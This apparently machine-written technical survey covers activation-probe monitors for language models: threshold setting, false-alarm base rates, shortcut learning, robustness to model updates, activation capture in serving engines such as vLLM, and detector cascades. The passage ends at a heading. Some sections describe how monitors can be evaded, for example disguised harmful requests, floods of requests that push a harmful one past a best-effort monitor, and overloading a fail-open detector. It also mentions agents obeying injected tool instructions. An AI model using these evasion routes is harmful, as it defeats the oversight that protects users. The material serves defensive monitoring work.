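Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all possible thresholds, but an operator uses only one, usually set so high that few harmless cases reach it.

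In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as those about medical emergencies. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. The test data came from six other sources, including doctors' notes, conversations about mental health and requests to software tools. The average AUROC was above 0.91. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes cases, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model.

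Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes. Out of 100,000 conversations, such a probe would catch 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 24 would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probe can't be used alone where false alarms affect users directly, though it could be used to select cases for a check that takes more compute.

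Real traffic would probably be harder than the team's test data because it includes borderline cases. GPT-4o rated how high the stakes were in each test case, and the team discarded cases with middling ratings or low confidence. A small amount of data from the place of use helped a lot. Adding 32 labelled examples from the test sources improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the best language model. A developer with a mediocre probe may find that labelling some real traffic is the easiest way to improve it.

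*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found a wider gap between ranking and detection in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent built on Qwen2.5 7B received tool results that contained an attacker's instructions, and a probe predicted whether the agent would follow them in its next action. The agent tried each task ten times. One version of the probe ranked the attempts with an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow false alarms on 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once. Gao's main probe, at a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, had a false alarm rate of 18.7%, because the harmless tasks used to set the threshold differed from those in the test. The experiment was small and covered only one model, and the 38 tasks fell short of the 40 that Gao had set as the minimum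 for a firm conclusion.

False alarms add up over repeated attempts, as they do over the tokens of a long text. If a harmless task gives the detector $n$ independent chances to fire, each with false-positive rate $p$, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a detector has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it runs, and it runs ten times in a task, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, assuming the runs are independent. In practice they rarely are, so the false alarm rate has to be measured per task or per conversation, whichever the alarm would interrupt.

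Gao also calculates how many harmless cases a developer needs to set a threshold. Suppose the developer sets it at the highest score among $m$ harmless cases. If more than a share $\alpha$ of all harmless traffic scored above that threshold, all $m$ cases would have had to fall below it by luck, which has a probability of at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep that probability under 5%, the developer needs

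$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

Setting a threshold takes at least 59 harmless cases for a false-positive rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The cases must be independent and resemble the traffic, so ten versions of one prompt count as one case. With only the minimum number of cases, the threshold must be above every harmless score, and it may then miss most attacks. In a second experiment, with an agent that uses a web browser, Gao had only 23 harmless cases and therefore set no threshold.

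### Invented facts in long answers

Length also causes trouble for detectors of false statements. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to mark invented names, dates and citations while the model writes. Claude labeled the training answers by looking up each name or date on the web, and all of its tokens got the same label. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also trained small adapters inside the model reached 0.90, though adapters can change what the model writes. Semantic entropy, the main alternative, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. It reached 0.71 and is much slower.

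Obeso and colleagues then trained linear probes only on short answers to trivia questions, which are far easier to label. On long answers, these probes scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, and adding more trivia didn't close the gap. On short answers, the probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones. The probes did, however, work as well on medical questions, which were absent from training, as on general ones.

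Other evidence suggests that probes can tolerate changes of wording. *Legible Failures* (2026) studied probes that detect when a model mixes up which fact in its prompt belongs to whom. The team trained each probe once, then changed the names, the filler text or the amount of competing information. The probes still predicted errors better than the models' own confidence did for all six models, and for five of the six when the team made two changes at once.

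Obeso and colleagues' better probe found 72% of the invented entities at a 10% false-positive rate. Part of the remaining error may come from the labels. When the team inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. No probe can show near-perfect results against labels that are wrong that often. Obeso and colleagues don't consider the probes ready for production. When they stopped the model's answers to factual questions at high probe scores, they meaningfully reduced false answers but also lost about half of the correct ones.

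### The property or a surface cue

A probe can score well by detecting something that happens to accompany the intended property in the data, which researchers call shortcut learning. McKenzie and colleagues' probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but rated it low-stakes without the word "emergency". GPT-4o also tended to use words like "minor" and "trivial" in the low-stakes training examples, which could teach the probe similar shortcuts. The team removed the worst cases, but a phrase like "minor wound" could still mislead the probe in a serious situation.

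One check is to compare the probe with a simple classifier trained on word counts. When McKenzie and colleagues did this, their probe was clearly better on the outside datasets, so it must use more than vocabulary. Gao repeated the comparison on their data. At a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, a classifier using word statistics caught 38% of the high-stakes cases, the probe caught 50%, and the two together caught 64%. In the experiment with agents that received an attacker's instructions, however, a classifier that used only the visible text and another model's predictions did about as well as the probe, and the activations added nothing useful.

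Hard negatives show whether a probe has learned only to recognize the topic. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe flagged only 6.7% of short, harmless questions about security, so it has learned more than the topic. But it still flagged these questions at about ten times the rate of ordinary coding prompts. An average over all traffic would hide this difference, and security professionals would get most of the false alarms.

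Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, check whether a probe could have succeeded by memorising. The researcher assigns each word a fixed random label and trains an identical probe on these labels. Because the labels are arbitrary, a high score shows that the probe is flexible enough to learn arbitrary associations. The gap between the scores on the real and the random labels is called selectivity. A control task doesn't expose shortcuts, however. A simple probe that responds only to the word "emergency" could do badly on random labels and so pass. To find that fault, the researcher needs pairs of texts that differ in the suspicious word but not in the stakes, or in the stakes but not in the word.

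Running a probe on text from another model can also show what the probe has learned. Obeso and colleagues ran each of five models, with its own probe attached, on answers written by the other four. The AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. A model reading another model's answer hasn't invented anything in it, so the probe can't depend mainly on a trace left by inventing. It more likely uses the reading model's information about the subject, or how doubtful the text looks. Such a probe is still useful for finding errors, but it would be wrong to say it detects a model's awareness that it is making things up.

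### When the model changes

A probe is fitted to the activations of one model, but operators change their models often. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small open models, updated the models in twelve ways and ran the same probes again. The probes covered harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and requests the model should refuse. Duan counted a drop in AUROC of at least 0.05 as large.

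Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, caused a large drop in 2% of cases. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only small additions to the weights, caused a large drop in 43% of cases, and LoRA on a quantized model did so in 54%. Probes for personal data were the most affected, with large drops in 57% of cases across all updates, compared with 8% for the refusal probes.

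New probes trained on the updated model recovered 98% of the lost performance in the median case, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the relevant direction rather than removed the information. Duan therefore tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 damaged cases by a lenient standard, which required regaining only half of the lost AUROC, but the probes for personal data and harmful requests returned almost to their original level. When Duan fitted the map to mismatched pairs of prompts as a control, the probes got worse, so the method does depend on matching the two models' activations.

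*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* avoids part of the problem by giving the probe only the angles between each activation and the activations of several hundred fixed example texts. Any model can process the same texts, so a probe trained on one model can run on another without new labels. These probes also held up better than ordinary ones after updates. On average, a transferred probe kept at least 85% of its advantage over guessing, but some transfers did much worse. For predicting the correct answers to TruthfulQA's two-choice questions, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to about 0.73. A transferred probe therefore still needs to be tested on labeled data from the new model.

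### People who try to avoid detection

The shifts described so far are unintentional, but attackers deliberately look for inputs on which a detector fails, and they still find many. Kramár and colleagues tested detectors on harmful requests that another model had disguised, using an automated judge to check that the disguised versions still drew harmful answers. The selected probe missed 42% of them. Among language models that read the prompt, Flash missed 21% and Pro missed 34%. The team says that its improvements do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. A fixed collection of attacks is also easier to detect than attacks from a person who can keep trying, so the selected probe's 2.4% miss rate on known jailbreaks is little evidence that it would catch such a person.

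### A short test protocol

1. Decide what an alarm will interrupt (a message, a conversation or a whole task) and how many false alarms per thousand of these are acceptable. Count all errors in that unit.
2. Take the training, validation and test data from different sources. Remove test cases that are rewordings of training cases, and keep all versions of one request in the same set.
3. Build a separate test set for each way in which the traffic may differ from the training data, including length, number of turns, language and harmless requests on the same topic. Give each set its own error rates, with the number of cases.
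4. Set the threshold on harmless cases that resemble real traffic, with at least 299 independent ones for a 1% false-positive rate. Then leave it alone.
5. On the same cases, run a word-count classifier and a language model that reads the text. Swap suspicious words in and out of matched pairs, and train one probe on random labels.
6. Have people who know about the detector try to get past it, and count only attempts that still produce a harmful answer.
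7. Run the detector on live traffic for a while without acting on its alarms. Label a random sample of what it flags and a larger one of what it passes, because missed cases appear only in the second.
8. Repeat the test after every fine-tuning of the model, and do a quick check after quantization.

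## Copying activations out of a running server

A detector that scores live traffic needs activations from the server handling that traffic. In a research notebook, a few lines of code are enough to get them. The researcher loads the model in Hugging Face Transformers, a Python library for running models, and attaches a Python function, called a hook, to a layer. The hook runs every time the layer does and copies the layer's output to CPU memory. This is slow, but the delay is acceptable in an offline study. For *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), generating text and saving activations took weeks to months and filled about 3 TB.

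A company with users waiting can't accept such a slowdown, so it runs the model in a serving engine such as vLLM or SGLang, two open-source programs that answer many requests at once. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the interpretability company Goodfire had to modify SGLang's code to save activations. These engines are fast because of several optimisations, and a Python hook either disables them or misreads their results.

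### What a Python hook does to a serving engine

Continuous batching lets requests join or leave the batch at every forward pass, so short answers don't have to wait for long ones to finish. One pass may process 500 tokens of one user's prompt together with one new token for each of 30 other users. The engine puts all these tokens into a single table with one row per token, and it may split a long prompt over several passes. A hook therefore receives 530 rows with no indication of which user each row belongs to, and row 7 may belong to a different user in the next pass.

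Another optimisation reduces the time a GPU sits idle between kernels, the small programs it runs. A forward pass runs many kernels, and the CPU normally launches each one separately. During decode, a kernel can finish before the CPU has launched the next. vLLM avoids these gaps with CUDA graphs. At startup, it runs the model on dummy input and records the sequence of GPU operations, which the GPU can then replay without separate launches. Each recording fits only one batch size, so vLLM makes many. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) measured 1.8 seconds to record graphs for 60 batch sizes with Llama 2 7B.

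A CUDA graph doesn't record Python code, so a Python hook doesn't run when the GPU replays the graph. The recording also can't include any operation that makes the CPU and GPU wait for each other (*RoCoKV*, 2026), and a simple copy to the CPU makes them wait. To use Python hooks, the operator has to turn CUDA graphs off and run the engine in eager mode, where the CPU launches every kernel. In *Language Model Security Modules*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found that vLLM kept only 35 to 49% of its normal throughput when it ran Qwen3 4B, a small open model, in eager mode with a Python hook.

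Engines also fuse kernels, merging several operations into one so that intermediate results stay in the chip's fast memory. FlashAttention, the usual attention kernel, never writes the attention scores to the GPU's main memory, so a hook cannot read them. Elsewhere, a hook forces the GPU to write out and round a value it would otherwise have kept at higher precision, which can slightly change the model's output.

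PyTorch, the framework behind most open models, has a compiler that does such merging automatically. According to PyTorch's documentation, the compiler should support hooks that the user installs before compiling and doesn't change afterwards. An older version of the documentation says that, by default, the compiler doesn't detect later changes to hooks. An engineer who adds a probe to a compiled model may therefore get no data and no error message.

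### The volume of data

Take a model with 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and 2 bytes per number. Copying the stream after every layer produces

$$4{,}096 \times 2 \times 32 = 262{,}144 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 262 KB, for each token. A busy server might generate 5,000 tokens per second during decode and process 100,000 per second during prefill.

| What the server copies | Per token | At 5,000 tokens per second | At 100,000 tokens per second |
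|---|---|---|---|
| One probe score | 4 bytes | 20 KB/s | 0.4 MB/s |
| Residual stream, one layer | 8 KB | 41 MB/s | 0.8 GB/s |
| Residual stream, 32 layers | 262 KB | 1.3 GB/s | 26 GB/s |
| Seven such vectors in each of 32 layers | 1.8 MB | 9.2 GB/s | 184 GB/s |

The data usually travel from GPU to CPU over PCIe. With the usual 16 lanes, PCIe 4.0 can carry at most about 32 GB/s in each direction and PCIe 5.0 about 64 GB/s, though real transfers are slower. Either version can easily carry the residual stream of all layers during decode. During prefill, the residual stream would use most of the bandwidth of PCIe 4.0 or two fifths of that of PCIe 5.0, and copying seven vectors per layer would exceed the limits of both. An H100's memory has about 50 times the bandwidth of PCIe 5.0.

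Storage is also a limit. A server saving activations at 1.3 GB/s would fill 113 TB in a day. Goodfire saved activations from a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, for 3 billion tokens, and needed about 33 TB even after compression.

### DMI-Lib: copy on the GPU, export later

DMI-Lib makes use of the difference in speed between the GPU's memory and PCIe. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, describe how it captures an activation:

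1. Before the engine records its CUDA graphs, the engineer inserts a "HookPoint" into the model's code wherever a value is of interest. This takes two lines. The HookPoint passes the activation on unchanged and launches a kernel that copies it to another place in GPU memory. Since the copy is an ordinary GPU operation, the CUDA graph includes it and every replay repeats it.
2. The copy goes into a ring buffer, a block of memory of fixed size that the software fills from start to end and then reuses from the start. The buffer is separate from the memory for the KV cache.
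3. When the copy is complete, the kernel writes a short descriptor, with the copy's position and length and a flag for "ready", into a second ring that the CPU can check cheaply.
4. The CPU has already listed what each copy will contain, including the request, the token range and the shape. It can do this before the pass starts because the engine knows which tokens it is about to process.
5. A separate CPU thread watches for finished copies and moves several at a time over PCIe, while the GPU carries on with the next tokens. The thread matches each copy with the next entry in the list.
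6. Other threads cut the data into one piece per request and write the pieces to memory or a database.

The GPU waits for the CPU only if the ring is full. Goodfire built much the same pipeline for SGLang but left out CUDA graph support because it needed only prefill. The pipeline processed 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with 8 GPUs, so ten such machines could process the 3 billion tokens in six hours.

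Yu and colleagues compared DMI-Lib with other tools on an H100, using 500 recorded chat requests and models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. With seven hooks in every layer, DMI-Lib added 0.4 to 6.8% overhead. PyTorch's Python hooks added 34 to 60%, and NNsight, a popular research library, added 54 to 71%. NNsight has since become faster, at least in its version for vLLM. *vLLM-Lens*, which describes a capture plugin of the same name, found that one NNsight release was 10.6 times slower than the plugin, but that a development version was about as fast on one GPU.

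A second experiment shows where the time goes. It measured single steps of a 1.7-billion-parameter model with 64 requests at once.

| Method | Overhead in prefill | Overhead in decode |
|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 1.4% | 5.1% |
| DMI-Lib with Python callbacks in place of the GPU copy | 21.6% | 63.7% |
| Transformers' built-in option to return activations | 106.2% | 11.3% |
| PyTorch hooks | 114.4% | 116.7% |

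Transformers' built-in option barely interferes with the model's computation, but the GPU has to wait while the data move to the CPU. This wait more than doubles the time for prefill, which produces activations for thousands of tokens at once, but matters much less in decode. The Python callbacks transfer data in the background, but they prevent CUDA graph replay, which matters most in decode. PyTorch hooks make the GPU wait and also prevent graph replay.

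DMI-Lib also uses little memory. With a 2 GB ring, an H100 running a 14-billion-parameter model could process 116 requests at once instead of 124. Most HookPoints left the model's output bit-for-bit identical. The exceptions were hooks on attention's queries and keys at 16-bit precision, where extra rounding changed the output.

On a vLLM server that exported the activations of every layer, DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time per output token at up to 16 requests per second. For Llama 3.1 8B at one of these rates, the time rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. The first version of vLLM Hook, a plugin from IBM, made each token take five to eight times as long at just one request per second, because it waited for each copy to finish. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that builds the capture into the CUDA graphs by default, and it describes the remaining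 overhead in decode as small.

### When the link is full

No pipeline can export data faster than PCIe can carry it. Yu and colleagues tested this limit by running only prefill, which produces activations fastest. A small set of hooks added 13 to 32% to the running time. Turning on all 325 hooks, including those for attention patterns, which contain a score for every pair of tokens, added 575 to 726%. The work then took about seven to eight times as long as without hooks, which is not much better than with PyTorch's hooks, which added 807%. A larger ring delayed the slowdown but did not prevent it.

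DMI-Lib offers three ways to deal with overload. The operator can switch off some hooks before the run, which removes their copies from the CUDA graph. With a reduced set of hooks, the overhead was between 0.4% and 17%. If the remaining hooks still produce too much data, the default policy keeps all of it and pauses the model when necessary. A best-effort policy instead stops recording some requests, either the newest ones or those that don't match a pattern the operator chose. Before each pass, the CPU writes a list of the requests to keep, and the copying kernel reads it, so the graph doesn't change.

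In the overload test, dropping requests reduced the overhead from 692% to 56%, which is still too much for most uses, so choosing fewer hooks should come first. Dropping is also risky for a safety monitor. If a busy server stops recording the newest requests, an attacker can send a flood of harmless prompts and then a harmful one that no detector checks.

### Which row belongs to whom

Exported activations are useless if the software assigns them to the wrong request. *Undercurrent*, from the firm Wrynx, gives the procedure for vLLM. At each pass, the engine's scheduler has a list of the requests in row order. For request $i$, it knows how many tokens the engine has already processed, $c_i$, and how many it will process now, $n_i$. The request's token number $\ell$ in this pass, counting from 0, is then at

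$$\text{row} = n_1 + \dots + n_{i-1} + \ell, \qquad \text{position} = c_i + \ell.$$

If the position is at least the length of the prompt, the token belongs to the answer. Here is one pass with three requests, again counting from 0:

| Request | Prompt length | Already processed | Tokens in this pass | Rows | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 57 | 1 | 0 | 57 (answer) |
| B | 900 | 512 | 256 | 1–256 | 512–767 (prompt) |
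| C | 30 | 30 | 1 | 257 | 30 (answer) |

A probe trained on the last token of the prompt can't score request B yet because it needs the activation at position 899, which a later pass will process in some other row. The software therefore has to repeat the calculation at every pass.

Many probes also keep a running state between tokens, such as a moving average, which has to stay with the request. Zhang and colleagues sent 852 prompts to a server twice each, using a probe to decide whether to refuse each answer. They then kept the same probe and threshold but changed the software to store the running state by row and not clear it for new requests. Of the 1,704 decisions, 904 changed, and the server released 878 answers that it had previously refused.

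A hook can also read the wrong vector without triggering an error message. In vLLM's version of Llama, each layer adds the previous layer's MLP output to the residual stream in a fused kernel. A layer therefore returns two tensors, its own MLP output and the stream so far. If a hook takes only the first, the scores are meaningless, as they are when a probe is attached to the wrong layer. Undercurrent adds the two tensors, and stops with an error if a layer returns anything it doesn't recognise. It stores the sum in new memory because vLLM soon overwrites both originals.

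Comparing the activations from Transformers and the serving engine on the same prompt can catch such mistakes. Undercurrent's test does this for two tiny models and allows a relative difference of 0.1%. Taking the MLP output by mistake would give a difference about as large as the activation.

The match will rarely be exact, because the rounding in a forward pass depends on which other requests share the batch. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, two copies of the same prompt received different decisions in 0.8 to 6.3% of pairs, even though the software kept every request's data separate. vLLM has a mode that removes this effect but reduces throughput.

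### Queues for slow probes

Once the activations are on the CPU, a slow probe can fall behind the model. Undercurrent gives each asynchronous probe its own queue for each request, with room for 32 activations by default. When the queue is full, the software can discard the oldest activation, discard the new one, or make the model wait.

*Undercurrent* reports a test of all three with GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, on a laptop CPU. The probe took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took per token, and the queue had four slots. With both discarding methods, the model kept its speed and the probe processed about half of the 1,008 activations. When the model had to wait, the probe processed all of them, but throughput fell by 53%.

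If the probe is meant to catch harm as it appears, discarding the oldest activations is usually better, because the probe then scores the latest part of the answer. But the discarded activations can include all those from a short harmful passage. A low score from a request with missing activations is therefore weak evidence that the answer was harmless, and the software should save the number of missing activations with the score.

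The same laptop runs also timed inline probes, which must finish before the model can continue. Eight small neural-network probes took 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the time the model needed. These figures don't carry over to a GPU server, where a token may take only a few milliseconds and every activation must first be copied to the CPU. *Undercurrent* makes no claim about the overhead on GPUs. Its connection to vLLM uses Python hooks and therefore works only in eager mode, which on its own can cut throughput by half or more.

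### Models that fill several GPUs

Large models don't fit on one GPU. With tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix and computes part of each layer, and then the GPUs add up their results. A hook inside a layer may capture only part of a vector. After the GPUs have added their results, each has the complete residual stream, so a tool can copy it from just one. vLLM-Lens does this, and Goodfire chose the same point to avoid assembling vectors from eight GPUs. DMI-Lib, which can hook any point, saves whatever each GPU has and labels it so the user can join the parts later.

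Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, built a system for models of up to 70 billion parameters on four workstation GPUs. It applies the logit lens, a method that runs an intermediate activation through the model's unembedding to find out which token the model would predict at that layer. Computing this during generation would produce a score for every word in the vocabulary, at every layer and for every token. Their system instead saves only the newest token's activations at each step and computes the predictions in one batch after the answer is finished, keeping just the top few. For 1,500 tokens of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers of width 8,192, the activations take up

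$$1{,}500 \times 80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.97 \text{ GB},$$

or 5.9 GB if the system saves the attention and MLP outputs too.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the system produced 20 to 25 tokens per second, while an older tool that reruns the model for each layer produced 0.6. The abstract gives a range of 20 to 100 tokens per second, but the detailed results lie between about 17 and 28. Those results warrant some caution because one table's caption still contains an instruction to replace dummy values, and the 1,500-token run takes 61 seconds in one place and 75 in another. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models ran at nearly the same speed, which suggests that a fixed cost per step limits the smaller one. The system handles only one request at a time, so it suits a researcher studying a large model but not a company serving many users.

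For research that involves many simultaneous requests, vLLM-Lens may be the better choice. Saving one layer's activations for all tokens of a 30-billion-parameter model made vLLM about 20% slower. The plugin has also run probes on models of up to a trillion parameters across several machines.

### Choosing what to copy

Few detectors need all layers and all tokens. A probe on one layer needs 8 KB per token instead of 262 KB, and if it reads only the last token of the prompt, it needs 8 KB per request. It is better to choose the layers and tokens before training the probe. If a detector on all layers performs only slightly better than one on a single layer, the improvement may not justify copying 32 times as much data.

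A monitor can't read the activations of cached text, but vLLM always processes at least the last token of a prompt, so a probe on that token still works. Since version 0.18, vLLM can also save activations. In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, Schmitt-Ulms explains that the engine stores them in the same paged memory as the KV cache, so they are available again when a prompt repeats. For Qwen3 8B, saving four layers takes 268 MB per 8,000 tokens, which adds more than a fifth to the size of the KV cache. The feature saves activations only for the prompt, not the answer, and its first version paused the model while writing them to disk. It was meant for collecting training data rather than for monitoring.

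Whether to keep or drop activations under load depends on what they are for. Someone collecting them to train a probe can pause the model while the data is copied, since nobody else is using it. Someone who only wants statistics on live traffic can discard the activations from randomly chosen requests and record how many were discarded. A detector that has to check every request can't drop anything, and the model's users won't accept delays, so it should export as little data as possible.

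The best way to do that is to compute the score on the GPU. Like DMI-Lib, Zhang and colleagues capture the activation inside the CUDA graph, but they keep it on the GPU, where a second kernel applies the probe and updates each request's running state. With vLLM's usual optimisations on, the server kept at least 96% of its throughput. When the CPU evaluated the features of a sparse autoencoder or a similar network instead, throughput fell to between 17 and 22% with 128 requests at once. The detector read only 15 features, so there was little data to move, but the GPU had to wait for the CPU each time. Blum and colleagues also leave the computation on the GPU and export a few bytes per request.

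A capture inside a CUDA graph can fail without an error, for instance if the engine loads an older recording that doesn't include it. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by having the capture write the current step number next to the activation. If the number doesn't match the expected one, the server treats the request as unchecked. Their software doesn't support speculative decoding or models spread over several GPUs.

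Exporting only scores also protects users. Decoders like those of Pan and colleagues can recover information about a conversation from its activations, so an archive of activations needs the same access controls and deletion dates as an archive of the conversations. Anyone with access to the archive can also use it in ways nobody planned when collecting it, for example by training a new probe for health or political views and running it on old requests. By default, Undercurrent logs the shape of each activation but not its values, and its documentation advises operators to disclose what they monitor and not to infer sensitive traits. Scores need protection too, because a record that a probe flagged someone's message as a medical emergency is medical information.

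## Deciding what happens when a detector fires

When a detector's score crosses its threshold, the server can log the exchange, pass it to a more compute-intensive classifier, stop the answer, generate a different one or switch on steering. The choice depends largely on how often the detector will fire on harmless requests, because some of these responses disrupt those users much more than others.

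| Response | Cost to the operator | Effect of a false alarm on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Log for later review | Storage and reviewers' time | Nothing visible, but a stranger may read a private conversation |
| Escalate to a costlier classifier | One run of that classifier | Perhaps a short wait |
| Stop the answer | Only the tokens already generated | The answer breaks off or never starts |
| Regenerate, perhaps with a weaker model | A second answer, plus a new prefill if another model writes it | A longer wait and perhaps a worse answer |
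| Switch on steering | Little computation | An altered answer that the user may take for a normal one |

Detector errors do the least harm when the only response is to log the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-based method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, the server adds a short instruction, and Claude writes a brief safety assessment of the conversation with a priority score for human review. This takes little extra compute because the conversation is still in the KV cache. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Few users would accept 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations if each alarm blocked an answer, but reviewers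 can start with the highest priority scores. Logging does reduce privacy, and Fable's users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, according to thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

False alarms are hardest to correct when the user can't see how the system responded to the alarm. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would respond to some requests about developing advanced AI with interventions hidden from the user. It expected these to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and withdrew the policy after researchers protested (Willison, 2026). Someone who gets a refusal can complain or rephrase the request, but someone who gets a secretly weakened answer may rely on it. Steering in response to an alarm carries the same risk unless the operator tells the user.

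### Before the next token or alongside it

An inline monitor can act before the next token, but its running time delays the answer. *Undercurrent* estimates the delay per step as

$$\Delta \approx \sum_{e} m_e\,(t_c + t_{p,e}),$$

where $m_e$ is the number of activations that detector $e$ reads in the step, $t_c$ the time to copy one activation to the CPU and $t_{p,e}$ the time to score it. If a detector reads four layers and needs 0.2 milliseconds to copy and 0.3 to score each activation, it adds 2 milliseconds per token. That is more than an eighth of the 15 milliseconds that MLPerf's interactive test allows.

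An asynchronous monitor adds no such delay, but its result may arrive after the user has read the harmful passage. Undercurrent gives asynchronous probes up to 30 seconds after the end of an answer to finish processing their queues. Asynchronous monitoring is fine for logging, and it can also work for stopping a very long answer if the operator accepts that some of the harmful text will reach the user.

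Even an inline monitor can't stop an answer immediately on a batched server. vLLM schedules each step for all its requests together and checks for cancelled ones only before the next step. A request therefore produces at least one more token after the step in which the detector fires, and a few more under heavy load. An operator can keep these extra tokens from the user by always holding back the latest tokens of the answer. At 15 milliseconds per token, holding back 16 tokens delays the text by about a quarter of a second.

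If a hook pauses the model until a slow detector finishes checking one request, the rest of the batch waits too. In a batch of 64, a 250-millisecond pause adds up to 16 seconds of waiting across the batch, nearly all of it for people whose requests raised no suspicion. *Undercurrent* warns against such pauses when a server handles many requests at once. The server can instead keep generating and withhold the text until the detector finishes, which wastes some computation if the answer turns out to be harmful.

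The operator also has to decide what happens if the detector crashes or takes too long. A system that fails open lets the answer continue, and one that fails closed stops it. *Undercurrent* recommends failing open for quality monitors and failing closed for safety checks, where unchecked text is worse than an interrupted answer. Failing closed turns technical faults into refusals, so a detector that times out on 0.1% of requests adds 1,000 refusals per million requests. Failing open gives attackers a reason to overload the detector, because answers then continue unchecked.

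As a safeguard, Undercurrent sends a warning and puts a detector back into its default mode after five failures in a row. But as the paper describes it, that mode has no time limit, so a detector that hangs could then hold up the server.

A detector can also fail to run on some traffic without crashing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. Operators should therefore count scored exchanges as well as alarms.

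### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that ten in a million exchanges are harmful, and that a detector catches 90% of harmful exchanges and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It raises nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. In general, if a share $\pi$ of exchanges is harmful, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-positive rate is $p$, the share of correct alarms is

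$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\,p}.$$

Catching all the harmful exchanges would add one true alarm. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.01% would remove 900 false alarms, but only about one alarm in twelve would then be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the rate would have to fall to 0.0009%, or nine false alarms per million exchanges. By Gao's formula, setting a threshold for that rate would require about 330,000 independent harmless cases.

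Adding another classifier is easier. Suppose a language model reads the 1,009 flagged exchanges and classifies 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones as harmful. About 8 true alarms and 20 false ones remain, so more than one in four is correct, and the language model has read only 0.1% of the traffic. But because both detectors now have to fire, they catch 81% of the harmful exchanges instead of 90%.

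For this reason, builders usually set a low threshold for the low-compute detector. If it caught 99% of harmful exchanges and flagged 5% of harmless ones, it and the language model together would catch 89% of harmful exchanges. The language model would have to read 50,000 harmless exchanges and clear all but 20 to keep the number of false alarms the same.

### Cascades and their thresholds

Such an arrangement is a cascade. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate its cost per exchange as

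$$C = C_{\text{cheap}} + f \cdot C_{\text{costly}},$$

where $f$ is the share of harmless exchanges that the cheap detector passes on. They leave harmful exchanges out because these are so rare. A probe costs almost nothing, so a cascade that starts with one costs roughly $f$ times as much as running the costly classifier on everything. In their experiments, a moving-average probe in front of their largest classifier reduced the cost more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance.

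Some of their cascades even did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this is because the two detectors make different mistakes. The probe gives low scores to many harmless exchanges that the classifier would have flagged, so the cascade never sends them to the classifier. But an attacker who finds a way to get low scores from the probe also avoids the better classifier, and a test on a fixed set of attacks won't reveal this.

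The cascade of Kramár and colleagues has two thresholds. For a probe score $s$ and a language model's verdict $\mathrm{LM}$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the result is

$$
f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \mathrm{LM} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ 1 & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2. \end{cases}
$$

With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.95, for example, a prompt with a score of 0.03 passes, one with 0.98 sets off the alarm, and one with 0.6 goes to the language model. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more prompts to the language model. The upper threshold saves few calls if high scores are rare, and it lets the probe alone decide that a prompt is harmful. If an alarm blocks the user, the base rates above are a reason to set $\tau_2$ very high or leave it out.

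### Constitutional Classifiers++

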